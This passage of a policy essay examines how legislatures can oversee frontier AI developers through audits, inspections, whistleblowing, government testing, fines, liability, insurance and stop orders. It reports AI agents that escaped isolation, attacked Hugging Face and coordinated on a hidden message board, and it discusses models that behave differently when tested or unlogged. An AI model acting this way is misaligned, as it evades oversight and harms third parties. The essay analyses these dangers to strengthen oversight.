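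Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario, not as forecasts, and they depend heavily on the assumption that more computing power for safety research produces useful knowledge. The assumption seems reasonable for a company that wants the answers, but not for an indifferent firm that relabels its product research as safety research. Regulators can measure how much computing power a firm uses, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan acknowledges, and even sincere safety research can make models more capable. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by taxing developers to pay for outside research.

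### Rules that go out of date

Detailed rules could also make AI more dangerous by locking in old safety methods. Critics of regulation often draw a comparison with medicine, where a new treatment can take years to be approved. If AI regulators were equally slow, companies might have to protect powerful new models with techniques designed for much weaker ones. Requiring permission for every large training run could also delay experiments meant to make models safer.

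Suppose a law had required developers to measure safety by asking a model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. That would have been a sensible test for an early chatbot, but it would reveal little about an agent that behaves well when it recognises a test. A careful firm would have to run both the old test and a better one, and might lose time to competitors that ran only the old one. An indifferent firm would never have run the better test anyway. Outdated rules can therefore improve the worst firms' conduct while making it harder for the best firms to do more.

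This objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a safeguard, and it is one reason legislators prefer to require plans. It hardly applies to stop orders, if officials use them rarely, because stopping a model does not require anyone to use an old technique.

To address the problem, Jonas Schuett and colleagues proposed in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that governments start with broad principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as the science matures. Meanwhile, regulators would have to build their own expertise quickly. Coglianese and Lazer describe a related technique, in which the binding rule stays general and officials put the detail into guidance that they can revise without new legislation.

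Broad principles go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, but they give an indifferent firm the most room for interpretation at the beginning, when the regulator has the least experience. A legislature could limit this risk by setting a detailed minimum and letting a firm substitute another method if it shows that the substitute works at least as well. This would let a careful firm use a better test without excusing an indifferent firm from the original one.

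### Looking for dangers that nobody has listed

All of these remedies work better when the danger is already known. Officials can put a known hazard on a list, ask for evidence about it in a safety case, or fund research on it. A law could also require a general search, by making each developer spend a certain number of hours on open-ended testing, admit outside researchers with no stake in the product, and pay anyone who finds a new kind of hazard. The rewards are perhaps the most promising, because an outsider who earns money by finding dangers may look hard even if the firm does not want to. But outsiders see only what the firm lets them see, while employees work with the models every day.

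Suppose the law requires a thousand hours of free testing for each new model, and two firms each assign ten people to do it. At one firm, a tester notices that the model answers a routine question slightly differently when she turns off the activity log. It may mean nothing, but it bothers her, and she spends three weeks finding out why. A tester at the other firm sees the same thing, cannot match it to any category on his form, and goes on to the next question. Both firms have met the requirement. An inspector who read the second firm's records would find nothing wrong, because the tester never wrote down what he saw.

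## How a regulator finds out whether firms comply

To check whether an AI company has kept its promises, a regulator has to get most of the evidence from the company. The company holds the model, the training records and the test results, and it employs most of the people who understand them. For an indifferent firm, this reliance affects *p*, the probability that the regulator notices a missing safeguard. The regulator also can't order a halt to a training run it doesn't know about.

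### Reports from the developer

Company reports are the cheapest source of evidence, and some facts, such as how a model behaved halfway through its training, are hard to get any other way. Lying in these reports is usually illegal. The Illinois General Assembly barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair to an honest firm whose tests missed something, but it also helps a firm that ran a few easy tests and truthfully reports that it found nothing.

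A firm can also choose which results to report. Suppose a developer runs five tests of whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, and gets success rates between 4% and 31%. If it publishes only the 4%, the report is misleading even though the figure is accurate, and an official can prove this only if she knows about the other four tests. Medical journals deal with a similar problem by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before starting them. An AI law could require developers to register their tests in the same way, although someone would still have to check that they had registered them all.

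### What inspections achieve

The best evidence that inspections change what firms do comes from workplace safety. Most inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected firms tend to be unusually dangerous, and simply comparing them with other firms is misleading. California's workplace safety regulator also inspected some randomly chosen firms in high-injury industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006.

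Injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26% after a random inspection. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales, payroll or credit ratings, and the inspected firms were no more likely to close. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, though that figure is an extrapolation well beyond the 409 firms in the study.

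A U.S. Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated its evidence as moderate. The regulator chose firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group by matching industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. Still, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes other explanations less likely. The department is responsible for federal safety inspections, so it had no obvious reason to understate their benefits.

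A factory inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but an inspector at an AI company could not tell from a site visit whether a model would deceive its developers. She could check whether copying the model weights really requires a second person's approval, whether anyone has switched off the monitoring of agents, and whether the tests described in the safety framework took place.

With only a dozen or so companies to cover, officials could visit every firm and choose the records to examine at random. If a fraction *f* of a firm's records contain a violation and an inspector reads *n* of them, her chance of finding at least one is

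1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a firm skips a required safeguard in 2% of its training runs, an inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen records has an 87% chance of finding at least one violation. If the firm skips it in 0.1% of runs, the chance falls to about 10%. Random inspection is therefore likely to detect habitual violations but to miss a single dangerous one. Neither SB 53 in California nor SB 315 in Illinois provides for such inspections.

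### The auditors of Gujarat

Legislators often prefer private auditors to government inspectors because the state then does not have to recruit its own experts. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of this conflict of interest.

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team had to renew its certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking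 all the measurements. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around two industrial cities and randomly placed about half under new rules for two years, leaving the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

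- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit at nearly three-quarters of plants, while the engineers found such readings at only 19%. A reading just below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

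Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that could not choose or pay them. Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28% and reported that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

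A little algebra helps to explain the result. Suppose that a false report will bring an auditor future business worth *V*. With probability *b*, a second check exposes the report and costs the auditor *D*. A purely self-interested auditor lies if

*V* > *bD*.

Under Gujarat's old system, *b* was close to zero. The new system raised it to as much as 0.2 for any one reading, and cut *V* to almost nothing because plants no longer chose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

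Gujarat's success would be harder to copy in AI for two reasons. Pollution has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape human control. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish plants, and had temporarily cut off the water or electricity of almost 10% of them in the year before the experiment. If it had ignored bad reports, plants would have had much less reason to clean up, however honest the auditors were.

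The same conflict of interest arises outside pollution. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

American aviation goes further than private auditing, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to certify aircraft on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

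The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, about four in ten of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

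Delegation can work. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became very safe, and it could not have hired enough engineers to check every part itself. But delegation works only if the regulator understands the product well enough to ask about the dangerous parts. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible for pilot training did not know. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about the change.

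AI models also change between the first safety test and release, and often afterwards. An assessor who approves a model in March may know little about the version that customers use in June, unless the developer has to report each significant change.

### Who would audit the AI companies

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had sought the same requirement in California and New York, but it was dropped from both laws. California has since passed SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Under it, the state will designate qualified auditors, called independent verification organisations. The table compares the Illinois law and SB 813 with the two systems in Gujarat.

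| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The developer | The developer may pay, at market rates |
| Access | Visits in three seasons to take measurements | The same | "All materials reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Left to the parties |
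| Check on the auditor | Almost none | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | None | The state can withdraw its designation |
| Who sees the result | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer in full, the state and public with redactions | No duty to disclose it |

Illinois's audit system looks a lot like Gujarat's old one. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the auditor's findings. These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report this year. Unlike Gujarat's old system, the Illinois law does not limit how many years an auditor may work for the same developer. Its penalties fall on developers, so a careless auditor faces little risk under it.

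Suppose an audit earns the auditor $5 million a year in profit and pleasing the developer would secure four more years of work, so *V* is $20 million. Illinois has no second check, so *b* is close to zero and a lenient report is more profitable than an honest one. If officials repeated one audit in five, honesty would be the better choice only if an auditor caught being lenient stood to lose more than $100 million. Reducing *V* by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would be much cheaper.

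In Illinois, the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs. But it may require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect valuable secrets from theft, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check later. The law provides for access to "materials" and does not expressly give the auditor a right to test a model.

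The auditor's main task is to say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. She must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material departures from the rules, but she does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. An indifferent firm could therefore get a clean report every year by promising very little and keeping its promises.

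State officials will know less than the auditor. The developer must publish a redacted report and a summary within 30 days, and it sends officials the same redacted report. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, but it gave officials no clear right to obtain one. Giving the full report to a few officials with the necessary clearance and redacting only the public version would be safer.

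According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, state officials and others.

SB 813 will probably do more to improve auditors than to check developers. By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for auditors' expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending those who misrepresent their work or have serious conflicts of interest. Designated auditors will report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but not on what they found at particular companies. No developer has to hire an auditor under the scheme, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes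 as voluntary.

An early version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. The change was probably wise, since an indifferent firm would have looked for the most lenient certifier and then used the certificate to defend itself in court. But the change also leaves such a firm with little reason to hire an auditor.

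California's governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version covered only audits required by state statute, according to a California Legislature analysis. SB 53 requires no audits, so if the final law kept that definition, the registry would do little for frontier AI until California passed its own audit requirement.

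The federal FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would combine some features of both state laws. Its licensed assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, both during internal use and at release, which is more useful than checking whether the developer followed its own plan. Assessors could lose their licences, so *D* would be larger than in Illinois. But *V* would remain, because the developer would still choose and pay its assessor. Licensing would deter leniency only if officials repeated some of the assessments, which they could do only if they received the evidence as well as the verdict.

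A legislature could copy Gujarat's reform more directly. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. It could collect audit fees in the same way, pay auditors a fixed amount and assign them to developers at random. A second team could then repeat a fifth of the tests. AI is easier to audit than pollution in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

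The scarcity of auditors is a more serious obstacle. Assigning auditors by lottery achieves little if only three organisations can do the work and all of them hope to sell other services to the same companies. MultiState points out that Illinois left about a year and a half to build the expertise its audits will need. A higher fixed fee would attract more auditors. In Gujarat, the new fee covered the cost of an audit, which presumably helped.

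### Outsiders inside the company

An annual audit could miss several generations of models, but an evaluator who works inside the company can watch it make decisions and notice when it drops a scheduled test. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Because these pledges are voluntary, each company can decide which evaluators to admit, who pays them, what they may see and what they may publish, unless it gives up some of that control by contract. An evaluator who works inside the company but has no right to publish might be very well informed and still be of little use to the public. The company could also end the arrangement, and an indifferent firm would want to do so when it became inconvenient.

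An AI law could give embedded evaluators a stronger position, like that of nuclear inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It chooses and pays them, recovers much of the cost through fees on the industry, and moves them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. They can enter the plant without asking permission each time, and they report to the government.

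Even government inspectors can become too sympathetic to the firm they watch. In 2009, finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that an auditor deeply involved in a client's interests can stay impartial. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because auditors who wrote dishonest reports at one plant wrote more honest ones at another when their incentives changed.

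METR's investigation at OpenAI, published on 26 August 2026, shows how much outsiders can learn with good access. METR examined the behaviour and reasoning of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. It reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but it could not have worked out from its own computers why the agents attacked or how they had organised themselves.

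The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because investigators can study an agent's reasoning only if the developer has kept a record of it and lets them read it. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, since the attack was already public and an independent account was more credible than its own. A firm whose agents had escaped unnoticed would have had no such reason. A law could require developers to preserve these records and give investigators access after any serious incident, as airlines must preserve flight recorders after a crash.

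### Employees who speak up

An employee may know things that no auditor would think to ask about, such as a test that a manager cancelled after the first bad result. The Illinois General Assembly lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline, so they can report outside the company without having to find the right official. The legislature also exempts their reports from public records requests.

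Employees still have strong reasons to stay silent. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the report. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but employees who own shares still have a financial reason not to report problems that could lower their value. Anonymity is also weak in a small team. If only eight people saw a test result, a manager can usually guess who reported it.

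Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards the bill's critics had sought. The narrow definition of a covered employee is a particular problem at an indifferent firm, which could keep its safety team small and staff it with people who rarely worry. The employees most likely to notice a danger would then have the least protection.

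Law can protect employees who care about the danger, but it can't ensure that a company has any. Rewards might help by giving even selfish employees a reason to report. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected in large enforcement cases. A similar scheme for AI would need large penalties to fund the rewards, and would be most useful for clear violations that an employee could document.

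### Testing the model directly

Government testers can avoid many of these conflicts of interest by examining the model themselves. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported that the center found two new security flaws that, combined with another attack, let an intruder take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day. In the same period, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI had given the institute unusual access, including versions of the models with some protections removed.

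Both governments had OpenAI's cooperation. An indifferent firm could give testers a weak version of a model, or allow them so little time that they were unlikely to find anything. Officials could require a digital fingerprint of the model file to check that the tested model was the one in use. They would also need the right to choose their own tests and to examine models that the firm used only internally.

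A more fundamental difficulty is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that similarly detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, while on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by attaching emissions-measuring equipment to cars and driving them. Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer could report misleading results.

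The natural remedy, as with the cars, is to monitor a model in ordinary use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it for signs of deception. But the written reasoning may leave out what led to an action, and future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Every inspector would then have weaker evidence, even an embedded evaluator with complete access.

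*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty methods for monitoring models in use, verifying what they are doing and enforcing rules on them. For fifteen of these, a major provider already had the necessary technology in commercial use. But Ansari found that the fifteen were ready only if the company running the model cooperated and its users were not highly capable adversaries. None of the twenty was adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself. An indifferent firm falls somewhere between these cases, because it would install whatever monitoring the law required but would not mind if the monitoring worked badly.

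The ratings are uncertain. A second researcher independently rated seven of the twenty methods and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari did. One of the two disagreements was about reading a model's reasoning, which the second researcher considered further from ready than Ansari did.

### Regulators' staff and powers

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers of the four main public bodies. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, require access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can alert the office to suspected dangers. The office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work ranged from research funding to international policy, so only some of them worked on the safety of advanced models.

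The UK AI Security Institute has more technical expertise and much less authority. The British government gave its predecessor £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. It has no statutory power to make developers hand over a model, so it relies on those that do so voluntarily because they want its help or good opinion.

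The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so a developer that refused to sign one would not be breaking any law. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which mostly develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, less than a tenth of the initial British funding.

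California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53, mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The law did not give it the power to inspect companies or test models. The attorney general enforces the law and can demand documents in an investigation, but needs a reason to open one. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the design choices California still has to make. Until the office has specialists who can tell dangerous incidents from routine ones, it may have trouble distinguishing careful reports from evasive ones.

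A regulator would find it harder to recruit specialists than to pay for them. Employing 200 at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year. If ten large developers split that equally, each would pay $10 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million and far less for the leading firms. But the companies can offer recruits shares and the chance to work on the newest models. A regulator might do better to borrow experts for two or three years at a time, provided that none of them inspected a former employer or went straight to a company they had inspected.

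## Fines, liability and orders to stop

An indifferent firm that expects a regulator to catch it will still break a rule if the violation earns more than the penalty costs. If *G* is what the firm gains from the violation, and *p* and *F* are again the chance of detection and the penalty, the firm obeys only if

*pF* > *G*.

In the two-firm example, each firm gained 22 by cutting its precautions while competing for a prize worth 100. If a regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 44 to deter violations. If she catches one in five, it has to exceed 110, which is more than the whole prize. A firm with no other assets could pay at most 100, so raising the statutory fine above that would not deter it further. The regulator would have to catch more than 22% of violations to deter such a firm.

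### Fines and revenue

Leading developers now earn so much that most fines in AI law would hardly affect them. Annual revenue of $40 billion is a realistic figure to use as an illustration, since Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

The table compares this revenue with the maximum penalties in three laws and one bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill's fines would accrue daily, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, so the table assumes a violation that lasts a year.

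| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $40 billion | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| RAISE (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.0025% to 0.0075% | 13 to 39 minutes |
| AI Act (EU) | 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million a day, or $730 million a year | 1.8% | 7 days |
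| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown order | $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year | 18% | 67 days |

Suppose that omitting a safeguard would gain the company $250 million, after subtracting its own expected losses. Even if California were certain to detect the omission, it would have to prove more than 250 violations at the maximum fine to make the omission unprofitable. The European fine would deter the company if the chance of detection were above 21%. Detecting hidden violations that often would be hard, but a regulator with the right to inspect models might manage it.

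A daily fine suits a violation that continues after officials have found it, because the total grows until the company complies. But $20 million a day may be too little to enforce a shutdown. The company in the example takes in about $110 million a day. If a shutdown cost it half of that in profit, it would lose $55 million a day by obeying and $20 million by refusing. A stop order therefore needs stronger enforcement than a fine, such as a court that can jail executives for contempt.

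Small fines may deter more than this arithmetic implies if investors punish the company as well. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the market is expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion once its shares are on sale. A 1% fall in the share price would then cost its owners $10 billion, more than any penalty in the table. But investors don't always punish a company that is fined. Facebook's share price rose in 2019 on news that it would pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, over its handling of users' data, apparently because investors had feared worse.

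### Harm too large to pay for

Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms, so the amount it owes rises with the damage. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. It also costs little to run as long as nobody gets hurt. It works badly when the harm exceeds what the company could pay, or when the company can expect to escape a lawsuit because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace its source.

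Developers of frontier AI know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but the worst harms would far exceed what any company could pay, which undermines it. Shavell thought that society often needs both liability and regulation, and catastrophic risk is a clear case of this.

A company can pay for the harm it causes others only up to the value of everything it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 billion to the public, but it reduces the company's expected bill by only $1 billion. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, a company indifferent to the public harm will leave it out. Doubling the damages would not change its decision, because it could not pay the extra.

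Nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. The company's owners would die too, which gives even an indifferent firm some reason to be careful. But that reason exists whatever the law says, so liability adds nothing to it.

Tracing the harm to a model could also be hard. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a pathogen, the victims would have to show that he could not have succeeded with a textbook or a competitor's model. The developer would blame the terrorist, and the conversations needed as evidence might have been deleted. An indifferent firm would discount the damages it expected to pay by the probability that such a case would fail.

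Liability for smaller harms can already cost a developer far more than fines under the safety statutes. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, 1,500 times California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. The comparison is a little unfair, since the settlement covered hundreds of thousands of books, but it shows that a penalty is large enough for a company of this size to notice only when the law multiplies a modest sum by the number of victims.

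*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that courts should add punitive damages when a developer causes a modest accident that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI agent does $5 million of damage to another company, and the same failure had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The court would add $100 million in punitive damages. The developer would therefore pay for the risk before a catastrophe, which could put it out of business or kill the people who would have sued.

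This is a clever answer to the problem of collecting damages after a catastrophe, but it needs an estimate as uncertain as those a court would face under a duty of care. American law would also limit the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, which suggests a limit of about $45 million in this example. The prospect of a large award would also give an indifferent firm more reason to hide a near miss.

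### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require every large developer to buy insurance against causing a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for some of the risk through annual premiums, and the insurer would have a financial reason to check the developer's safeguards. The insurer might look for dangers that no statute lists, because it would have to pay for the harm they caused too.

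Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make them bear part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse to insure those who ignore safety standards. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality and hide information.

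Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. The market already gives a company a reason to protect its customers, because it will lose sales if its product hurts them, but gives it much less reason to protect other people.

Trout opposes a broad mandate that would cover routine accidents, and prefers a narrow one for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the few major developers would jointly own one specialised insurer that covered them all. This insurer could not lose customers to a more lenient rival, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would share the cost of their accidents. Trout would also forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owned, since it would be paying premiums to itself.

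Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could benefit from such a mandate, though he says it did not fund the research. His proposal is more restrictive than one would expect from an insurance lobbyist, who would presumably prefer competing insurers and a mandate covering every kind of accident.

The main difficulty with mandatory insurance is that the policy would be far smaller than the possible losses. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the law requires $20 billion of cover. The insurer would need to charge at least $20 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $10 million a year, but it would save the public $5 billion a year in expected losses. A developer that cared only about its own finances would pay up to $10 million a year for the safeguard. The insurer would not press for it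 much harder, because its loss is also capped at $20 billion.

According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. Companies list even remote dangers in these filings, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is not a careful estimate of what insurers could cover, but it is hard to dispute for a loss in the trillions.

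Insolvency is less of a problem for moderate accidents. A company worth $1 trillion can pay for a $1 billion accident several times over. In summarising what distorts frontier developers' incentives, Trout lists the race for market share, the high fixed costs of safety research, damage to the industry's shared reputation, and overconfidence. He does not list an inability to pay, which is the usual argument for making small firms buy insurance. Insurance would still help with a moderate accident if the insurer noticed risks that an overconfident founder had missed.

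Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plants must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the plant's policy covers, the operators of all the other plants contribute. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. The Japanese government has estimated that the 2011 Fukushima accident cost more than ten times as much. Congress also kept the federal safety regulator, which can shut a plant down before an accident.

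### Powers to stop a model

A stop order takes effect before the harm, so it does not depend on whether the company could pay for a catastrophe. According to the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, the US Commerce Department has already used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But export controls are mainly meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to stopping a company from training or using a dangerous model in its own data centre.

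Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises the draft. The table compares it with two bills before Congress and a power the European Commission already has.

| | Who decides | What justifies the order | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The federal government | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development or internal use |
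| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A system that officials consider capable of catastrophic harm | Operation of the system, which they could also slow down |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Release or use |
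| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A restriction that is "necessary and appropriate" | Availability in the EU |

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop models quickly and on very broad grounds. OpenAI has put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. An official could reasonably consider such a model capable of catastrophic harm even if it had good safeguards. The bill's test would then cover most leading models, and the department would choose which to stop.

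Anthropic's draft is much narrower. It covers only danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, so a new kind of danger would not count, however large. Outside evaluators would have to review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger of the listed kinds to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This would give officials a source of evidence besides the developer, but they would then have to persuade a judge.

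Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading companies caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft might still have applied to them, because its test is the risk of such harm in the near future, and a judge could treat a harmless escape as evidence of that risk. But the government would have to prove the risk for a model that few people outside the company understood. If experts disagreed, the model would probably stay in use. A compulsory safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

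The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. One department with clear authority is easier to hold to account than several with overlapping powers. But the government has restricted Anthropic's models, so the company has an interest in making such restrictions harder to impose.

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can first use its inspection powers and hold talks with the developer, which may offer binding commitments instead. This procedure is fair but probably slow. A developer that ignored the final decision would risk the 3% fine. The order would have little effect on a model used only inside the developer's own laboratories.

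### Dangers that move faster than officials

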